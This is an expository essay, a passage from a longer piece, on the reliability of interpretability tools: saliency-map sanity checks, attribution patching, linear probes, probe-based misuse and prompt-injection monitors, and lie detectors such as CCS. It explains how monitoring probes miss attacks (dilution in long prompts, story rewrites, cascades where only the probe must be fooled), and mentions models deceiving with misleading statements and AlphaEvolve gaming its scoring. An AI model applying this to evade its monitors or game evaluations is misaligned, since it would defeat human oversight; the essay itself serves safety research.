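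Part of the resemblance comes from the architecture. In a very simple convolutional network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. The same units are active across a uniform patch of sky, but the pattern changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the weights are random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the picture have a further problem, because a picture multiplied by random noise still looks like the picture.

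Adebayo and colleagues wanted their tests to lead to stricter evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods", but many readers took the tests as a verdict.

### Faults in the tests

The first objection concerned the signs. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, found in a 2018 note that their method passes the weight test when the signs are kept (cited in Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*). A minus sign means that a pixel lowered the score, so discarding it removes information. This objection supports the method only for users who look at signed maps.

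In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) altered a saliency method until it passed the checks. They computed a map for every possible label and kept a pixel only if it was most strongly associated with the chosen label. In a random network, a pixel is equally likely to be most strongly associated with any label, so with many labels the map goes almost blank, which counts as a large change. For a trained network, the new maps were about as good as the old ones. A method can therefore start passing the checks without becoming noticeably better at explaining a working network.

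*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) challenged the verdict on Guided Backpropagation. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A network with random weights may also respond mainly to the digit, because there is nothing else in the image. The two maps then agree even if the saliency method depends heavily on the weights. ImageNet pictures, which often have one object in the centre, could cause the same problem.

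In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researchers test it on. To isolate the effect of the weights, they have to compare maps task by task:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [ S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the saliency map (not the class score), M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last term is the probability of the task given the picture. The 2018 experiments covered only the natural task for each collection. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which they knew the correct map and expected a random network to produce an incorrect one.

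Their main design puts several objects in one picture. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. On the same picture, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither map looked like a random network's.

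A harder version places two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes. The correct answer is always the class from the first group, which includes espresso and banana, while the second includes baboon and payphone. After training, the network was right about 77% of the time. Given an espresso next to a baboon, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, whereas a random network's map highlighted both. Plain gradient maps showed the same difference, so Guided Backpropagation passed whenever the plain gradient did.

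One such task is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network, though the evidence consists of example maps that readers have to judge by eye. The practical concern remains for ordinary pictures with one central object, however the method handles an espresso and a baboon, because a user who gets the same map from a good network and a useless one cannot use it to tell the networks apart.

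Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between the weight test and a second test, in which they blurred the regions that a map rated highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell. A faithful map should pick regions whose loss lowers the score. On the first 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that some of the group had helped invent, clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation had done worse than both on the weight test.

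They trace part of the conflict to the similarity measure. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a perfect pass. The plain gradient of a deep network is itself very noisy, so it scores well partly for a bad reason.

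The other fault is randomizing from the top down. While the lower layers are intact, they still filter out a flat lake surface, and random layers above them can't restore the lost information. Strong signals from below also tend to stay strong. If two groups have the same number of activations but one group's activations are ten times larger, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to the next unit. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When the group randomized one layer of such a network, the network's class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

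This explains why a good map might change little in the early steps of the test. It explains less well why Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the whole network was random. Yona and Greenfeld's account of single-object pictures is a more convincing explanation of that result. Binder and colleagues accept that randomizing a model should change its explanation. They conclude that the test can detect whether randomization has any effect but should not be used to rank methods that pass. Their own blurring test also has a weakness, because it gives the classifier unnatural pictures.

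Researchers still use the weight test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image model. Other researchers have used random baselines to test sparse autoencoders, a later tool for interpreting language models.

### Whether the maps answer a useful question

None of this establishes that a map helps anyone do anything. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, started from questions that users have. Would a higher income improve this applicant's chance of a loan? Would this diagnosis change if the watermark on the X-ray did? They then proved a limit on methods with two properties:

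- Completeness: the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that divides credit using a rule from game theory. Their inventors had cited such properties as a reason to trust the methods.

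The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range in question. A black picture usually satisfies the second part. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to behave in any specified way near x while following simple bent lines elsewhere. Networks of ReLU units of moderate size qualify. Then for any rule that answers a question about the model near x from the feature's score alone,

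specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case rates of getting each of the two possible answers right. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for each, and no rule can achieve a better trade-off between them than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(x) − f(x̄), the total rise in output from the baseline. Suppose this rise is 3 in two such models. The first model's output may still be rising at x, while the second's has peaked at 5 above the baseline and is now falling. Both features score 3, but increasing the feature would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

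The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which reliably detects whether a model responds to a small enough change. It also concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The gradient had passed both tests in 2018, so passing them does not make a method useful. However, the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people look at whole regions of a map.

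The group's alternative is to change the input repeatedly and record the model's output. If the output changes smoothly, about 20,000 trials would detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works only for narrow questions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument, which the proof checker Lean has verified, relies on the fact that equally good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders.

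In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested the hospital's problem directly. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight background blur to one class of training pictures, and networks trained on these pictures learned to rely on the false clue. They then compared maps from these faulty networks with maps from sound ones, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

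The maps showed the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at pictures that contained it. On the hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation came closest to the ideal map, with a similarity of 0.81 against 0.65 to 0.67 for the other methods. But on pictures without the tag, the maps did not reveal the fault. The methods also raised false alarms. On X-rays with a tag, maps from a sound network that ignored the tag still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map of the tag alone. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

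The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who saw only the predictions gave the faulty classifier a median of 4. Those who also saw saliency maps gave it 3, whether or not they knew about possible false clues. The maps made people less confident, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group with a median of 2 knew about the possible false clues and used a different method, which measures how much a classifier relies on a concept the user names in advance.

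Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each of three false clues, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from an Integrated Gradients map whether the network was faulty. On maps from networks not used in its training, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with one set of pictures and at least 98% of the time with another. It was often right even when the pictures did not contain the clue. But it had learned from many networks with the same known fault, and a hospital looking for an unknown fault would not have such networks.

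Chaszczewicz finds the same cycle in several branches of explainable AI. Researchers propose a method and demonstrate it in a simple setting, someone devises a test that it fails, and later work disputes the test without establishing when the method can be trusted. *Attention is not Explanation*, a 2019 paper on language models, drew the reply *Attention is not not Explanation* the same year. Careful trials with experts have not always settled these disputes. Two studies of credit card fraud used the same task and experts, but only one found that explanations helped.

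Chaszczewicz blames the lack of a connection between methods and tasks. A claim that a method explains a model in general does not specify what a user should be able to do with the explanation, so each side can pick a test that favors its own position. She recommends building a method for one task and evaluating it on that task.

### Gradients in language models

Researchers who study language models use the same calculation for a more specific purpose: to find circuits, small sets of components and connections that produce a particular behaviour. The direct way to find a circuit is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that call for different answers, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the answer changes. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, this takes a separate run for every component, which requires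 a lot of compute in a large model.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the formula for a connection from component u to component v:

estimated effect = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

Here a_u and a′_u are the outputs of u on the two prompts, a_v is the input to v, and m is the measure of behaviour, such as the model's preference for one answer over another. The older methods do the same with pixels, multiplying a change by a slope. The calculation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

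Saturation causes errors here too, because the estimate misses connections that matter where the slope of the measure is close to zero. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues adapted Integrated Gradients, the remedy used for image classifiers. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the slopes along a path between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does between a black picture and a photograph.

Unlike saliency maps, this version produces estimates that researchers can check. They can measure the true effect of replacing an activation, and they can remove everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the behaviour survives. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) did this for anchoring, the pull that an earlier number exerts on a later estimate. It scored circuits of many sizes by how much of the behaviour they preserved, with 1 meaning all of it. EAP-IG beat the single-slope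 method in seven of eight comparisons. In models trained to follow instructions, the single-slope score fell as low as 0.84, while EAP-IG stayed above 0.91.

Other tests have found errors that averaging does not remove. Parts of a model's attention mechanism can compensate for one another, so the slope for one part understates their combined effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes the backward pass to account for this. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction for changes in the slope. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) examines whether errors measured on some components can improve the estimates for others. It also cautions that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because a circuit's parts act together.

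Researchers therefore use gradients mainly as a quick search. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to pick promising components with gradients and then confirm the choice by exact patching. The second step resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to change the input and record the result. Their theorem still applies to anyone who draws broader conclusions from the scores. But a circuit researcher wants to know the effect of one specified replacement, which is a narrower question than how the model behaves near an input.

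Researchers have thus narrowed the direction rather than abandoned it, and those who work on language models have also renamed it. The critics' findings mostly count against showing a person a heatmap and expecting them to notice an unknown fault, and nothing since 2022 in the dispute over the randomization tests has shown that this use works. Few of the findings count against using gradients to estimate a measurable effect with little compute. A team that dropped all gradient methods in 2018 because the maps looked like edge detection would have given up Integrated Gradients, the basis of EAP-IG. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find the connections that make a language model sound overconfident.

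## Probes that read information from a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from the activations of a larger model. It tests for information at a point between the model's input and output, whereas a saliency map traces an output back to the input. A researcher might use a probe to find out whether a language model distinguishes verbs from nouns, or requests for help with hacking from other requests.

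To build a probe, the researcher runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from them. The model itself does not change. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. For a yes-or-no property, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and training a probe for verbs produced w = (1, −1) and b = −1. For a word with activations h = (3, 1), the sum is (1 × 3) + (−1 × 1) − 1 = 1. The probe therefore gives a probability of σ(1), or about 73%, that the word is a verb. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

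Researchers began probing language models around 2015 because they knew little about what these models learned. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), they usually took high probe accuracy as evidence that a model had learned a property, and sometimes as evidence of how the model did its task. They took low accuracy to mean that the information was missing. Alain and Bengio, two of the pioneers, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

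### Control tasks

A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model has. The activations for a word usually reveal which word it is. A large enough probe could therefore memorise each word's usual part of speech, such as noun for "table", and score well even if the model had learned no grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a task that a probe can solve only by memorising. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred. "Table" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. They then defined

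selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The pair tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. They compared a linear probe with one that has a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which lets it learn more complicated rules. They also tried an untrained network that combines ELMo's word representations using random weights.

| Probe | Activations from | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
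|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could also memorise nearly all the random labels, so the gain is little evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

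Selectivity also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. Several earlier studies had found that probes labelled parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. The difference is 0.6 points, but it may arise only because the probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer. A probe on the untrained network reached 96.3%, so most of the accuracy required no learned grammar. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is given.

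Critics agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this makes pure memorising the best strategy, which is not true of any real language task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one could transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which also accounts for the effort of learning the task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the selectivity score would have ranked one type of probe last, although other tests had found it the most selective.

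Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections, and now adapt them to the confounder they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on the activations of a model that reasons in writing. Those probes might succeed just by detecting how far into the reasoning an activation occurs. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

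### Information that the model does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that the activations contain some information, and the model may ignore it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by erasing the information and measuring whether the model did its own job any worse. To erase what a linear probe has found, they remove the part of the activations that lies along its weights:

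h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

In the earlier example, w · h and w · w are both 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − (1, −1) = (2, 2). The weighted sum w · h′ is zero for every word, so the probe gives every word the same answer. Another probe might still detect the property along a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training new probes and removing the directions they used, until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label.

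They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018 that predicts words in a sentence. Removing anything from the activations can make the model's predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
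| Detailed part of speech | 89.50% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.53% | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.00% | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but BERT predicted words just as well after this information was erased. Erasing parts of speech clearly made its predictions worse. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because erasing them meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much harm. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property harmed BERT's predictions, though six is a small number for such a comparison.

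The finding about phrases also has limits. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. In this experiment, BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.71% to 56.89%.

Other experiments that Belinkov reviews give mixed evidence on whether models use the information that probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test whether verbs agree with their subjects, so the probe must have found something the model uses. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property never varied, which made it useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it. Belinkov concludes that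 probes can show whether a property is easier to extract from one set of activations than from another. To find out whether the model uses the property, a researcher has to intervene on the activations, as Elazar and colleagues did.

### From explanation to monitoring

A company that wants to catch people misusing its model can ignore much of this dispute. It needs a classifier that flags harmful requests and leaves the rest alone. A probe can serve as that classifier even if the model doesn't use the same information, or if the probe does some of the computation itself.

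Probes are attractive for monitoring conversations because they need little extra compute: the model has already computed the activations. Having an equally capable language model read every conversation could double the compute required. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a probe as its first stage for this reason. Other researchers have trained probes to detect lies or used them as a baseline that more elaborate interpretability tools should beat.

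But memorising is still a problem for a monitor, because a probe that has memorised the style of its training attacks may miss attacks written differently. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in seven open-weight models. The researchers trained each probe on one collection of malicious requests and one of ordinary instructions, with at most 500 examples from each. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new examples from the same collections, but they caught only between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a different collection of malicious requests. They still labelled most new harmless requests correctly, which means they labelled most unfamiliar requests as harmless, whether malicious or not.

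Three further tests suggested what the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, with no access to activations, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original collections.
- The team replaced harmful words with innocent ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the results as harmless. When the team reworded the same harmless sentences, this rose to between 83% and 100%.
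- The probes flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program).

However, when Wang and colleagues prompted three of the models to classify requests as harmful or harmless, the models were right at least 96% of the time. Hewitt and Liang had worried that a probe might succeed even if the model had not learned the property being tested. Here the reverse happened, and the probe failed to detect a distinction the model could make.

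Wang and colleagues argue that the weakness is inherent to probing, since it persisted when they changed the layer, the type of classifier and the kind of model. That conclusion is too strong, because they never broadened the training data. If all the attacks come from one collection and all the harmless requests from another, a probe can separate them by style, and training doesn't penalize this.

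### The Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. Their roughly 3,200 training prompts were mostly short, but some test prompts contained up to about a million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), with the harmful request placed before, after or between large amounts of code.

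A probe of this kind scores every token and then combines the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 5, while tokens of ordinary code score −1. If the prompt also contains 20 tokens of code, the average is 2 and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the attack. The linear probe that averages its scores missed 99.13% of the long attacks.

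An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others:

score = Σ_j exp(q · y_j) (v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)

Here y_j is the activation of token j after some processing, q determines how much weight the token gets, and v determines what it contributes. The probe adds up several such scores, each with its own q and v. Each score is still a weighted average, so hundreds of thousands of small weights can together outweigh a few large ones, and the probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

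The researchers then tried MultiMax, which replaces each average with the highest single value of v · y_j. Extra code can't dilute a maximum, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. As a compromise, they selected a design that computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so one odd token has less influence.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
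|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, windows of ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Probe from automated search | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

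The overall error covers nine kinds of test prompt, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked well but was 22 times as expensive. The selected probe did nearly as well without any long training prompts. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the averaging had hidden it. A team that dropped probes after the 99% failure would have wrongly concluded that the activations were at fault, when the problem was in the last step of the calculation.

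Even with the new design, the selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

One of the better designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from the attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between that probe and the best possible performance. It also found a version of MultiMax on its own. Its final design performed about as well as the selected probe, but the comparison slightly favours AlphaEvolve because its scoring included some long prompts. AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the scoring. When the team used it to write attacks, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring counted those crashes as successes.

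Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining a probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model classifies only those where the probe's scores fall between two thresholds. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Google has since drawn on this work to add probes for cyberattacks to the public versions of Gemini.

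The team admits that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. This was a mild test by the standards of Nasr and colleagues, because the attacker wrote each story in one attempt, without learning from earlier failures.

### Whether the newer probes generalize

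The Gemini results answer part of the criticism from 2025. The selected probe missed 8.58% of new short attacks, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It flagged 6.71% of harmless questions about security, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, compared with 14.09% for Flash. But all the attacks concerned one subject, and security experts curated the short ones for both training and testing, so the shift from training to test data was easier than a shift between datasets that different groups built for different purposes.

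*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examines probes that look for prompt injections in the material an AI agent reads. Anthropic already runs such probes in many of its products. In the usual training data, an injection tends to appear at certain points in a conversation and makes the text longer. A classifier that used only position and length, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. AUROC is the probability that a random attack ranks above a random harmless case, so guessing gives 0.5.

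Kale and Vishwanath then added harmless training examples that matched the attacks, using both the same conversations without the injection and harmless text in the same format. They tested six models and kept the type of classifier fixed. For applications in the training data, the probe's median false-alarm rate fell from 59% to 17% on conversations without an injection, and from 95% to 11% on harmless text in the attack format. The probe still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. So the training data caused most of the false alarms, contrary to the claim that such shortcuts are inherent to probing.

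Even with better data, the probe was less reliable in applications that were absent from training. False alarms stayed low, but at the standard threshold it caught only 58% of injections without special formatting, down from 89%. It still ranked most attacks above harmless text, which suggests that the threshold caused part of the drop. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, which may also partly explain their low figures.

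Models recognise harmful requests when asked, so another remedy is to ask them and then read their activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction to classify the request and placed the probe at the end of that instruction. They used 13 collections, training on several and testing on one they had left out. The instruction improved the AUROC by up to about four points on average. For one Llama model, it raised the score on HarmBench from 81 to 91 out of 100. Even 81 is well above chance, and Wang and colleagues' probes had detected almost none of the harmful requests in that collection.

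Asking the model to sort requests into "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking it to sort them into "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on matched harmful and harmless requests, and similarly describes the probes as detecting risk rather than assessing context.

The largest test so far, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), used about a million labelled passages of conversation. It tested a probe that the company Reflection AI built for its own model. The probe updates a running memory with each token, so it can take earlier messages into account. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language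 model, caught 72.7% by reading the text. The probe's detection kept improving with more training data, up to the full amount available.

That comparison favours the probe, which had specialised training, while Kimi K3 is a general model that judged each passage in one attempt. On single requests from an outside benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. The probe also flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions from another source, while the language models flagged at most 0.09%. Probes trained on enough varied data can therefore work on new material, but a language model is still the safer choice for unfamiliar requests, which is a reason to use both.

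An attacker who adapts to the probe is a harder problem. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, the share that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the program that produced the attacks had received no feedback from the probe. Kale and Vishwanath cite work showing that someone who knows about a probe can write inputs whose activations look harmless, but did not test such attacks themselves.

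A cascade makes this weakness more serious because the language model never checks a request that the probe has confidently passed, so an attacker only has to fool the probe. The best evidence that fooling the probe is difficult comes from Constitutional Classifiers++, where a probe makes the first check and paid testers found only one serious vulnerability.

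## Lie detectors built from probes

Researchers training a probe can label harmful requests by reading them, but lies are harder to label. A model lies when it states something it believes to be false, so labeling a lie requires knowing what the model believes. A model that gives a wrong date because it learned the wrong date is mistaken, not lying, but a classifier that separates true statements from false ones would still flag the error. Such a classifier could also miss deception that involves no falsehood. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

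Researchers can't look up a model's beliefs, and they can't rely on asking the model, since one that lied once may lie again. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, add that a model can base its reply on anything in the prompt, so clever prompting alone can't reveal what it believes. Researchers usually question the model when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to lie, and treat a consistent answer as its belief. If the model lied even then, they would record the wrong belief.

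### Probes trained on true and false statements

Early lie detectors used truth as a stand-in for belief. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt one that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier in 2023. They ran labelled statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" through Meta's LLaMA 30b and trained a probe, a small neural network, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. On scientific facts, a topic absent from the probe's training data, it was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer.

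They then negated some of the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probe was right about only 37% to 41% of these, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised its accuracy to between 53% and 60%. The probe had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

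Levinstein and Herrmann expected more negated examples to help, but they also objected more broadly that many properties match the labels in any set of training statements, and a probe may learn any of them. Researchers can also label only what people know, so if a future model encodes facts that people don't know, nobody can supply labels for the questions where a lie detector would be most useful.

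### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a way to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on a rule of probability: if "cats are mammals" has a probability of 90%, its negation must have 10%. The researchers turn each question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the last word gives less away. Then they train a linear probe p to minimise

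L = (1/n) Σᵢ ( [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + [min(p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻))]² )

The first term penalises pairs whose probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. A pair at 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.01, while a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25. The loss doesn't determine whether a high or a low output means "true". In their tests, the researchers used whichever reading was more accurate.

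Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to induce more wrong answers by beginning each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result was encouraging because CCS was meant to recover a model's knowledge even when its output is false.

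A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is not specific to knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe gives x⁺ the value h and x⁻ the value 1 − h. One value is then 1 and the other is 0, so they add up to 1 and the smaller is 0. Both terms of the loss are therefore zero, and the probe gets a perfect score whichever property it tracks.

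The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a probe, or whether a linear probe could represent it. So the group tested CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than guessing at whether a review was positive, and from many random starting points it learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

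A third prompt explained, with examples, that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it gave no opinion on the question being asked. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies but did fairly well on other topics.

More data would not fix this, because each new question adds a term to the loss that the letter-counting probe also makes zero. Labels would specify which property the probe should find, but CCS was meant to avoid labels. Researchers could add more rules that beliefs should satisfy, which might exclude letter counts and bananas, but the beliefs of any coherent character satisfy the same rules. Models learn to predict text by people of every political and religious persuasion, and representing what those people believe helps with this prediction. Burns had suggested that there would be few such sets of beliefs,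 so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

CCS therefore works only if knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the Yes/No difference is gone. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), an attempt to repair the method, identifies this as an implicit assumption. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made similar predictions to principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency. A team working on CCS at the end of 2023 had about as good a reason to stop as the designers of gradient-hiding defences had in 2018, because the explanation of the failure also applied to versions nobody had built yet.

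### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

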